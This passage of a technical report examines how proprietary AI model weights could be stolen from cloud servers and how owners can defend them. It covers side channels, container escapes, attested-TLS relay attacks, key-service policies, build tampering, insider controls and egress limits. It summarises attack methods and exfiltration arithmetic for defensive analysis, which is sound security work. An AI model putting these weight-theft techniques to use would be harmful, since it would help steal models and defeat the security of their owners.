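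ETH Zurich's VMScape attack, from September 2025, exploits gaps in the defences against Spectre. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* reports that the attack breaks the isolation between host and guest and can expose cryptographic keys. The security company Kaspersky considers it more realistic than earlier research that assumed an attacker already controlled the host, because "if the server is already compromised, the damage is already done." That should not be true of a confidential virtual machine. Kaspersky also reports that the researchers found AMD's SEV gives additional protection against VMScape.

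Amazon is also trying to rule out leaks caused by errors in the hypervisor's code. *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi) describes the formal verification of Nitro's hypervisor, which means proving mathematically that the code does what its specification requires. Such a proof would make escapes less likely but would not by itself cover flaws in the processor.

### Container escapes on shared AI services

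The NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects containers to GPUs, and many AI cloud services depend on it. In July 2025, Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* described a flaw in the toolkit that let a malicious container take full control of the host. Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, considered the flaw most dangerous for services where customers run their own containers on shared GPU servers. From the host, an intruder could steal or alter the data and proprietary models of every other customer on the same server.

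This is the most direct route from a co-tenant to the weights, because the intruder could copy whole files instead of leaking a byte at a time. Wiz's demonstration only ran a harmless command on the host, but in earlier research Wiz had used similar flaws to reach sensitive customer data at the AI service Replicate and the cloud provider DigitalOcean. It also found a comparable escape in the same NVIDIA toolkit in 2024.

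The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity. NVIDIA's advisory, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), lists "information disclosure" among the possible results. Wiz reported the flaw on May 17, and NVIDIA published its bulletin 59 days later, on July 15. Wiz published the details on July 17, so a provider that waited for the bulletin had two days to install the fix.

Wiz concludes that containers are not a strong security barrier and recommends adding at least one that is, such as a virtual machine. Confidential Containers add this barrier by running each pod in its own virtual machine. A malicious customer who broke out of a container would still be inside their own virtual machine, which holds no other customer's model. Kata Containers, which has no memory encryption, would also have contained this escape. The enclave matters if the intruder also breaks out of the virtual machine.

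Neither helps if the model owner lets untrusted code run in the same pod as the weights, because code that escaped its container would have direct access to the weights inside the enclave.

### Sharing one GPU

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides a data centre GPU into up to seven parts, each with its own computing cores and memory. Cloud providers can rent the parts to different customers. NVIDIA says MIG isolates each part's entire path to memory, but researchers have found two exceptions.

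Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) found in *TunneLs for Bootlegging* that all the parts share a component that stores recent address translations. By deliberately filling it, a program in one part could signal to a program in another. On Puzl, a commercial cloud, the researchers sent up to 31 kilobits per second this way with about 99.8% accuracy.

This is a covert channel, so a co-tenant can't use it to take weights unless a program on the victim's side cooperates. But if someone has planted malicious code next to the weights, that code can use the channel to send data out, bypassing the network and any limit on its traffic. At that speed, a 400-gigabyte model would take more than three years to send, while a 32-byte key would take less than a hundredth of a second.

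The second exception concerns a newer version of MIG that NVIDIA designed to work with confidential computing. In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues tested it on an H100. When a program in one part of the GPU starts a new computation, certain memory reads in the other parts take slightly longer. By timing its own reads, a co-tenant could work out which language model a neighbour was running and estimate the length of its prompts and answers. This attack needs no cooperating program, but it doesn't reveal any weights.

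NVIDIA says in its documentation that its confidential mode mitigates such attacks. Gu, Levine and colleagues could not check this because NVIDIA had not yet released the driver that combines MIG with confidential mode. The finding is still a reason to doubt the claim, since the leak crosses the hardware partitions that NVIDIA relies on.

Another attack, GPUHammer, damages a model instead of copying it. It flips bits in a GPU's memory and can reduce a model's accuracy by up to 80%, according to The Hacker News (2026). University of Toronto researchers demonstrated it on GPUs with GDDR6 memory, not the high-bandwidth memory of the H100 and B200.

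End users of an AI service can share a running model as well as a GPU, because the server often processes their requests together. Zhou and colleagues describe how one customer's requests can affect the speed of another's, and say that people who exploit this typically want to infer prompts or answers. An enclave around the model doesn't separate these users, because all their requests run inside it.

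### Separate GPUs in one server

A customer who rents a whole GPU avoids leaks between its parts, but may still share the server's ordinary memory and the connections between GPUs with other customers.

*NVBleed* (2025) finds that timing variations in NVLink can leak information between customers who use it. Encrypting NVLink traffic, as Blackwell GPUs do, hides the contents but not necessarily the timing.

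*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a leak between GPUs that share only the host's memory. When one GPU sends a lot of data to that memory, another customer's accesses to it take slightly longer. On a rented Blackwell machine, the delay was 15 to 19 nanoseconds and appeared in 93% to 100% of paired trials. The delay depended on how fast the first GPU sent data and how much memory it used.

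This channel is a poor tool for stealing weights. It reveals only the amount and speed of the traffic, not its contents. It also requires the neighbour to send at least about 2 gigabytes per second from the GPU to the host for a sustained period while the host's memory is busy. Weights travel the other way, from the host to the GPU, and on the Blackwell machine the results in that direction were inconsistent.

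### Scattering the weights in GPU memory

CloakLM, software that Jain and colleagues presented in June 2026, is meant to make a stolen copy of GPU memory hard to use. Programs that serve language models normally store the weights in long, unbroken stretches of memory, roughly in the order the model uses them. Someone with a raw copy can use that order to reconstruct the model.

Jain and colleagues consider three attackers:

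- another customer's virtual machine, or a host that isn't running the model, which reaches the GPU over the management network or through a modified driver
- another customer's GPU on the same NVLink or other accelerator network
- a person with physical access who attaches a device to record PCIe traffic.

CloakLM loads the model's layers in random order and scatters the weights across GPU memory in 2-megabyte pages. A 400-gigabyte model would fill about 200,000 pages. The GPU has a map of where each page is, so the model runs normally, but a thief who copies the memory without the map gets the pages out of order. CloakLM can reshuffle them periodically. It also fills spare PCIe capacity with meaningless data to slow down copying and confuse anyone recording the traffic.

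CloakLM was tested on models with 8 to 30 billion weights. Without it, up to 11 gigabytes of a model could be reconstructed from a memory copy in about eight hours, but with it, not even 64 megabytes could be reconstructed in the same time. The extra PCIe traffic increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

They also simulated the eavesdropping described in *Hermes Attack*, using a small image classifier. Shuffling alone reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 0.9 to 0.5, which is no better than guessing between its two categories.

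CloakLM had no measurable effect on the speed of answers. The extra traffic added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per billion weights, which would come to nearly four minutes for a model with 200 billion weights. Shuffling the pages added about 1.5 seconds per GPU.

Jain and colleagues call their goal "cost imposition, not secrecy", and say CloakLM succeeds if reconstructing the model costs more than training an equivalent one. Their experiments don't establish that, because eight hours of effort costs far less than training a frontier model. The simulated thief tried different orders of the pages until the model gave a known correct answer. A better thief might compare the pages' contents to work out which belong together, but the researchers did not test this. They acknowledge that determined attackers may eventually get around the defence.

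The evidence that a co-tenant could copy GPU memory is weak. Jain and colleagues say that the TunneLs study showed a host that wasn't running the model stealing a GPU's entire memory. But TunneLs, by Zhang, Allen and colleagues, lists no such theft among its contributions. They did build a program that copies GPU memory, using a modified NVIDIA driver, but they used it to study how the GPU organises its memory, and their attack was the covert channel. Someone who can modify the driver on the victim's server already has far more control than an ordinary co-tenant.

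There is even less evidence about the second attacker, a neighbouring GPU. Jain and colleagues did not test CloakLM against it, and the study they cite for it is about network cards that read another computer's memory directly.

CloakLM also assumes that the host's operating system, hypervisor and firmware are trustworthy. It therefore doesn't protect against a host administrator, or a co-tenant who has escaped and gained the same access, because either could read the map. It would be most useful as an addition to an enclave, against someone who can copy a GPU's unencrypted memory but doesn't control the host.

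### Renting the whole server

A model owner can avoid most co-tenants by renting a dedicated host, a server that the provider reserves for one customer. The table compares renting a dedicated host with renting a whole GPU in a shared server.

| What customers share | Published attack | What it revealed or gave access to | Does a whole GPU remove the risk? | Does a dedicated host remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
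| Processor | L1TF Reloaded, VMScape | Keys and other memory | No | Yes |
| Container software on the host | NVIDIAScape | Control of the host | No | Yes, if the owner runs no untrusted containers |
| One GPU | TunneLs, Behind Bars | A covert channel; which model a neighbour runs | Yes | Yes |
| NVLink and host memory | NVBleed, the memory timing channel | Timing of a neighbour's traffic | No | Yes, within that server |
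| Data centre network | Suggested by Jain and colleagues, not tested | – | No | No |

A dedicated host differs from a shared one mainly in who else may use it. Google and Amazon told Hertogh and colleagues that both kinds run the same hardware and software. The provider's administrators can still control a dedicated host, its technicians can still open it, and the management network still connects it to other machines. A dedicated host therefore does little to protect against insiders at the provider.

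Customers also still share the network between servers. Jain and colleagues point out that data from several customers may pass through the same switches, and that GPU enclaves don't encrypt it there. In systems where NVLink connects a whole rack, such as NVIDIA's 72-GPU Vera Rubin, a customer who rents only some of the servers might share NVLink switches with others.

Leading AI developers publish little about where their models run. Jain and colleagues write that large-scale services typically use dedicated servers, because the models are too big to leave room for other customers. They give no figures, but the largest models can need more memory than eight B200s have. Smaller models are more likely to share a server, as are early versions or copies that a developer's staff use for experiments.

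For the largest models, co-tenants are probably a smaller threat than the provider's own staff, and renting whole servers removes most of the risk from co-tenants without an enclave. A company that puts a smaller proprietary model on a shared GPU service has more to gain from a confidential container, though much of the benefit comes from running the container in a separate virtual machine.

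## Can weights still leave through keys, code or the model owner's own staff?

A model owner can have its weights stolen even if the enclave hardware works perfectly, because people and software outside the enclave decide who receives the decryption key and which program may use it.

In their design guide, Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide risks into systemic and introduced. Systemic risks come from components that every owner has to rely on, such as processors, hypervisors and accelerators. StackWarp and TEE.fail both exploited systemic weaknesses. Introduced risks come from how an owner designs, builds and configures its own service. An owner has much more control over these than over systemic flaws, about which it can do little except install patches quickly or, at RAND's highest security level, employ experts to look for unknown flaws.

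### Where the key service runs

The provider already stores the encrypted weights, so it lacks only the means to decrypt them. A good key service never releases its master key, but it decrypts on request for anyone its policy allows. A thief therefore needs permission to use the key, and anyone who can edit the policy can grant it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the service. Their guide doesn't discuss who could change the policy of a service inside the enclave, so part of the table's second column doesn't come from the guide.

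| Where the key service runs | Who could change or bypass the release policy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own key service | The owner's cloud administrators, anyone who takes over their accounts, and the provider | Little extra work, but the owner has to trust the provider |
| A machine that the owner controls | The owner's administrators, and anyone who breaks into the machine | Building a secure service and checking attestation correctly |
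| Inside the enclave | Whoever can approve new versions of the enclave's software | Keeping the key when the enclave shuts down |

The provider's key service is the most convenient option because some of these services can already check an enclave's attestation. But the owner sets the key's policy through an ordinary cloud account. In the guide's example, an attacker takes over the owner's administrator account at Amazon, finds the encrypted weights in storage and identifies the key that protects them. With "a simple policy edit", the attacker can then decrypt the weights without accessing the enclave.

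The provider could also bypass the policy, because it has network and physical access to the key service. It would then have both the encrypted file and the means to decrypt it, so the weights would not be protected from the provider. The enclave would still keep out other tenants and administrators without access to the key service, but the owner would have to trust the provider as a company, as with ordinary cloud encryption.

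If the owner runs the service on its own machine, the provider can't edit the policy. Trustee, the Confidential Containers project's key broker, can run this way. The owner then has to protect the keys, secure a connection over an outside network and validate attestation reports correctly, and the guide warns that the engineering is challenging. An ordinary virtual machine rented from the same provider wouldn't protect the key, because the provider's administrators could read it from the machine's memory.

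Running the key service inside the enclave comes closest to meeting RAND's condition that the key never leave the enclave, but some confidential virtual machines have no persistent storage for the key. The guide's workaround is to keep one enclave running permanently and hold the key in its encrypted memory. If that enclave crashed, the owner would presumably have to re-encrypt the weights from another copy, which would also need protection. The owner also needs a way to pass the key to updated software, and someone who controls the updates could approve a version that leaks it.

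Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every decryption, wherever the service runs. For the riskiest models, they suggest keeping the service offline until a server needs to load the weights. That would suit servers that run for weeks better than deployments that start new servers all day as demand changes.

### Attested connections that end at the wrong machine

The key must also reach the right enclave. Some products check this with attested TLS, which adds an attestation report to TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. The report should show the client what software is at the other end before the client sends any secrets. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found two ways to make such a connection end at the wrong machine.

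In a diversion attack, an attacker who has the attestation key of any genuine machine in the world redirects the client's connection to that machine. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses designs that send the attestation report in place of the server's usual identity certificate. In these designs, the client learns that a genuine enclave is running the expected software, but not whose enclave it is. According to *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026), TEE.fail, WireTap and BadRAM have since exploited this weakness in practice.

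In a relay attack, the attacker forwards the client's request to the real enclave and presents the enclave's report as their own. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) tests seven methods for tying a report to a connection during setup, using ProVerif, a program that searches mathematical models of protocols for attacks. None of the seven prevented relay attacks.

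One common method puts a hash of the server's public key and the client's nonce in the attestation report. This shows that a genuine enclave created the key pair, but not that the enclave is at the other end of the connection. An attacker who obtains the matching private key can complete the connection and read whatever the client sends. In their response, *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, developers of the affected product Cocos AI, acknowledge that its security depended entirely on that key staying secret.

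The affected products include Contrast, Edgeless Systems' software for running confidential containers, and the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

| Product | Response by late September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 | New design in version 0.9.0 |
| Contrast | Security advisory on July 29; version 1.16.0 apparently contains a fix |
| Meta's Private Processing | Still vulnerable, according to the researchers |
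| Test software adopted by the Confidential Computing Consortium | Archived on July 22 |
| Privasys | Moved two software libraries to a different method on September 4 |

Sardar and colleagues wrote in September that Contrast was still vulnerable, but later that month OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) limited the problem to earlier versions. Sardar and colleagues may have written before the fix came out, or they may not consider it sufficient. Owners who use Contrast should at least avoid versions before 1.16.0.

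The security firm Trail of Bits had audited Meta's system without finding the relay attack. Miladinovic and colleagues point out that the audit did not use formal methods, the kind of mathematical analysis ProVerif performs.

#### How serious the relay attack is

The attacker first has to extract a private key from an enclave or predict it. Miladinovic and colleagues call this "non-trivial" on current, properly configured hardware. But the attacks on AMD and Intel processors show that keys can leak, sometimes without physical access. A weak random number generator could also make a key predictable. Sardar and colleagues cite a flaw that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success, though they don't show that it compromised any of these products.

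The researchers call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. They note that the relay flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, higher than Fabricked or Staleus. This comparison is weak evidence, because AMD's scores leave out the loss of confidentiality and TEE.fail has no score.

Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the researchers broke a particular protocol design, not the hardware or attestation itself. Anjuna sells confidential computing software, but its distinction is sound. An owner can replace a faulty protocol with a software update but can't add replay protection to a processor's memory.

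A model owner risks sending the decryption key to an impostor. In the guide's design, the key service encrypts the decryption key with a temporary public key from the enclave's attestation report. Someone who intercepts the connection gets only ciphertext, but anyone with the matching private key can decrypt it, so the design also depends on the enclave keeping that private key secret.

#### Fixes

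Sardar proposes setting up the encrypted connection first and asking for the attestation report afterwards. The report can then include a value that both ends calculate from the connection's own secrets. Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, describe how Cocos AI now does this:

binding = Hash(public key ‖ exported value)

The ‖ sign means the two items are joined. The exported value comes from the connection's secrets and the client's nonce. In a relay attack, the attacker has one connection to the client and another to the enclave. The two connections have different secrets, so the value in the enclave's report doesn't match the one the client calculates, and the client rejects the report.

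Sardar knows of no attack on this approach, but a formal proof is still in progress. The connection also opens before the report arrives, so the client has to wait for the report before sending anything secret.

Correct software matters as much as a sound design. In August 2026, Cocos AI disclosed two more flaws, both rated critical. One could let its software accept an AMD report even when the field tying the report to the connection was empty or missing.

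*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which ties attestation to the current connection without changes to the application or its TLS library. *TEE Anchor* (2026) instead describes a way to prove which organisation the machine belongs to. This helps if the organisation is trustworthy and its buildings prevent physical attacks, but not if the model owner suspects that organisation.

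### Outdated enclaves that keep their access

An attacker doesn't need to divert a connection if the key service still accepts an enclave version that the attacker can break into. Suppose the model owner finds a bug in version 1 of its inference program and releases version 2. The owner adds version 2 to the key service's policy but forgets to remove version 1. A host administrator could then start version 1 on a fully updated server. The hardware would correctly report that version 1 was running, the key service would release the key, and the administrator could use the bug to read the weights.

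Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack and say its effects could be devastating. Requiring up-to-date processor firmware doesn't prevent it, because the flaw is in the owner's program.

The owner has to withdraw an enclave's key access whenever it retires the enclave, especially if the reason is a security flaw. This is harder during a gradual update, when the old and new versions run side by side. If the owner identifies container images only by their signatures, the policy also needs to exclude old versions explicitly, because their signatures remain valid.

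Debug mode creates a similar weakness. If the key service releases keys to an enclave in debug mode, an attacker can watch the program run. The guide warns that an owner who allows this has probably also allowed the weights to be decrypted outside an enclave.

### Approved code that leaks

Even the current version of the code may be unsafe. Attestation identifies the code an enclave is running but doesn't check it for flaws. If the owner has approved a program that leaks the weights, the key service will release the key to it.

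According to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Edgelesssys/Contrast package*, one of Contrast's start-up components wrote a secret belonging to the customer's workload into the Kubernetes logs. It did so at the default logging level, so the leak affected every installation that hadn't changed the setting. Attestation could not have warned customers, because the software was the version they expected.

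GitLab also describes a flaw involving encrypted storage. An attacker could prepare a disk whose encryption key they knew, and the enclave would open it without an error. The enclave would then write secret data to the disk, and the attacker could read it.

The policy that limits the host's commands can also be faulty. CVELogic's *Contras Affected by CopyFile Policy Subversion via Symlinks* (2026) describes how symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, could subvert the checks in Contrast's policies on files copied into the guest. The flaw scored 8.1 out of 10 for severity. In August, Edgeless Systems disclosed a more serious flaw, in which the policies that Contrast generated did not detect every substitution of one container image for another.

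Attackers have many places to look for such flaws in an inference program. It includes an operating system kernel and large libraries such as PyTorch, and it must process data that the host can tamper with on the way in. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend removing everything the program doesn't need, closing unused network ports and starting from an empty container image.

### Checking the source and the build

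The guide recommends that everyone who relies on an enclave be able to inspect its source code. The provider and the model owner could share the code privately or publish it so that users can inspect it too. Sharing the code need not expose the model, because the guide treats the enclave program as a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets and receives the weights and architecture encrypted. A developer whose inference software is a trade secret may still be reluctant to show it to a cloud provider.

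An audit of the source code doesn't show that the finished program matches that code. An attacker who broke into the build system could add a few lines that copy the weights. The owner might then sign the resulting program and add its measurement to the policy, after which every attestation check would succeed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore consider the build system an especially attractive target.

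A reproducible build makes this kind of tampering easier to detect. Two parties separately build the program from the same source code and check that the results are identical to the last bit. This has to work for every stage, typically compiling the program, packing it into a container image and turning that into an enclave image. If one stage adds something like the current time, the results will differ even though nobody has tampered with them.

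Matching results don't prove that the program is safe, because if both parties download the same malicious compiler, both will produce the same malicious program. The guide cites a 2016 security talk in which researchers showed that tools for building SGX enclaves came from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

Without a reproducible build, the parties can compare the finished program with its source code using analysis tools. They can also use a program that an independent group has built and checked, provided they can verify the group's assurances.

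In its May 2025 report on ASL-3, Anthropic said that for code repositories containing model weights and security infrastructure, it requires extra reviews of some changes and cryptographic signatures on submitted code. It also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. Signatures help trace a harmful change to the person who submitted it, but reviewers still have to recognise that the change is harmful.

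### The model owner's own staff

The model owner's employees write the enclave's software, approve its measurements and set the key service's policy. An employee who can do all three alone, or an outsider who has stolen that employee's credentials, can obtain the weights even if the enclave keeps out the cloud provider.

Employees may not need to get past the enclave to steal the weights. Owners usually train models outside one, so the unencrypted weights are on the training servers before anyone encrypts them for the inference service. Researchers may need more copies to fine-tune the model or study how it works. Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their guide to inference and warn that an insecure backup can defeat all the protection they describe.

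They suggest two ways to deal with the unencrypted copies left over from training. The owner can tighten security on the training servers and destroy those copies once the encrypted version is ready, or it can train and encrypt the model inside enclaves, so that even its own staff never have direct access to the weights. The first option is simpler, but it leaves the weights exposed during training and only works if the owner finds every copy.

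Anthropic introduced what it calls two-party control for copies of the weights that staff still need. An employee who wants access has to identify themselves with a physical security key and give a reason. A second person then has to approve the request, and the permission expires after a limited time.

Two-party control makes one dishonest employee, or one stolen account, much less dangerous. It doesn't stop two people who work together, and it is weaker if approvers accept requests out of habit. To protect an enclave, the rule would also have to cover changes to the key service's policy and the signing of new software. Otherwise a single employee could approve a program that leaks the weights without ever requesting access to them.

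Anthropic was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls when it published the report. By its own account, it still could not stop sophisticated insiders in August 2026.

### Limits on outgoing data

Anthropic's report also describes limits on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights. Like the caps RAND recommends, these limits rely on the weights being so large that copying them out should take long enough for the company to notice the theft and block it. Anthropic did not publish the limits, which it called preliminary and more experimental than its other measures. It hoped eventually to set them low enough to make an undetected theft very difficult, even for someone who had already broken into its systems.

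The time a theft takes depends on the amount of data and the speed of the connection. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending it at 1 gigabit (1 billion bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits per second, it takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days.

| What leaves | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte of weights | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
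| 125 gigabytes, the reduced model in RAND's example | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| A 32-byte key | Less than a millionth of a second | 26 millionths of a second |

A security team has a reasonable chance of noticing a transfer that lasts nine days. It has much less time if the thief first shrinks the model, as the second row shows. The limit also has to apply to the combined traffic of all servers. If each of 100 servers may send 10 megabits per second, a thief who controls all of them can send a gigabit per second and take the terabyte in 2.2 hours.

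Setting a low limit is harder for a popular service, because the limit has to leave room for the answers. If an average answer is 3 kilobytes, 10 megabits per second allows only about 400 answers a second. A company can set a much lower limit for a research system that returns short results, as RAND proposed.

These limits protect a large file but not the small key that unlocks it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say an owner can keep the encrypted weights in less secure storage, such as a cloud storage bucket. A thief might be able to copy them from there, bypassing the limits, and could then wait for the key to leak. Changing the key later would protect new copies of the weights, but not the one the thief already has.
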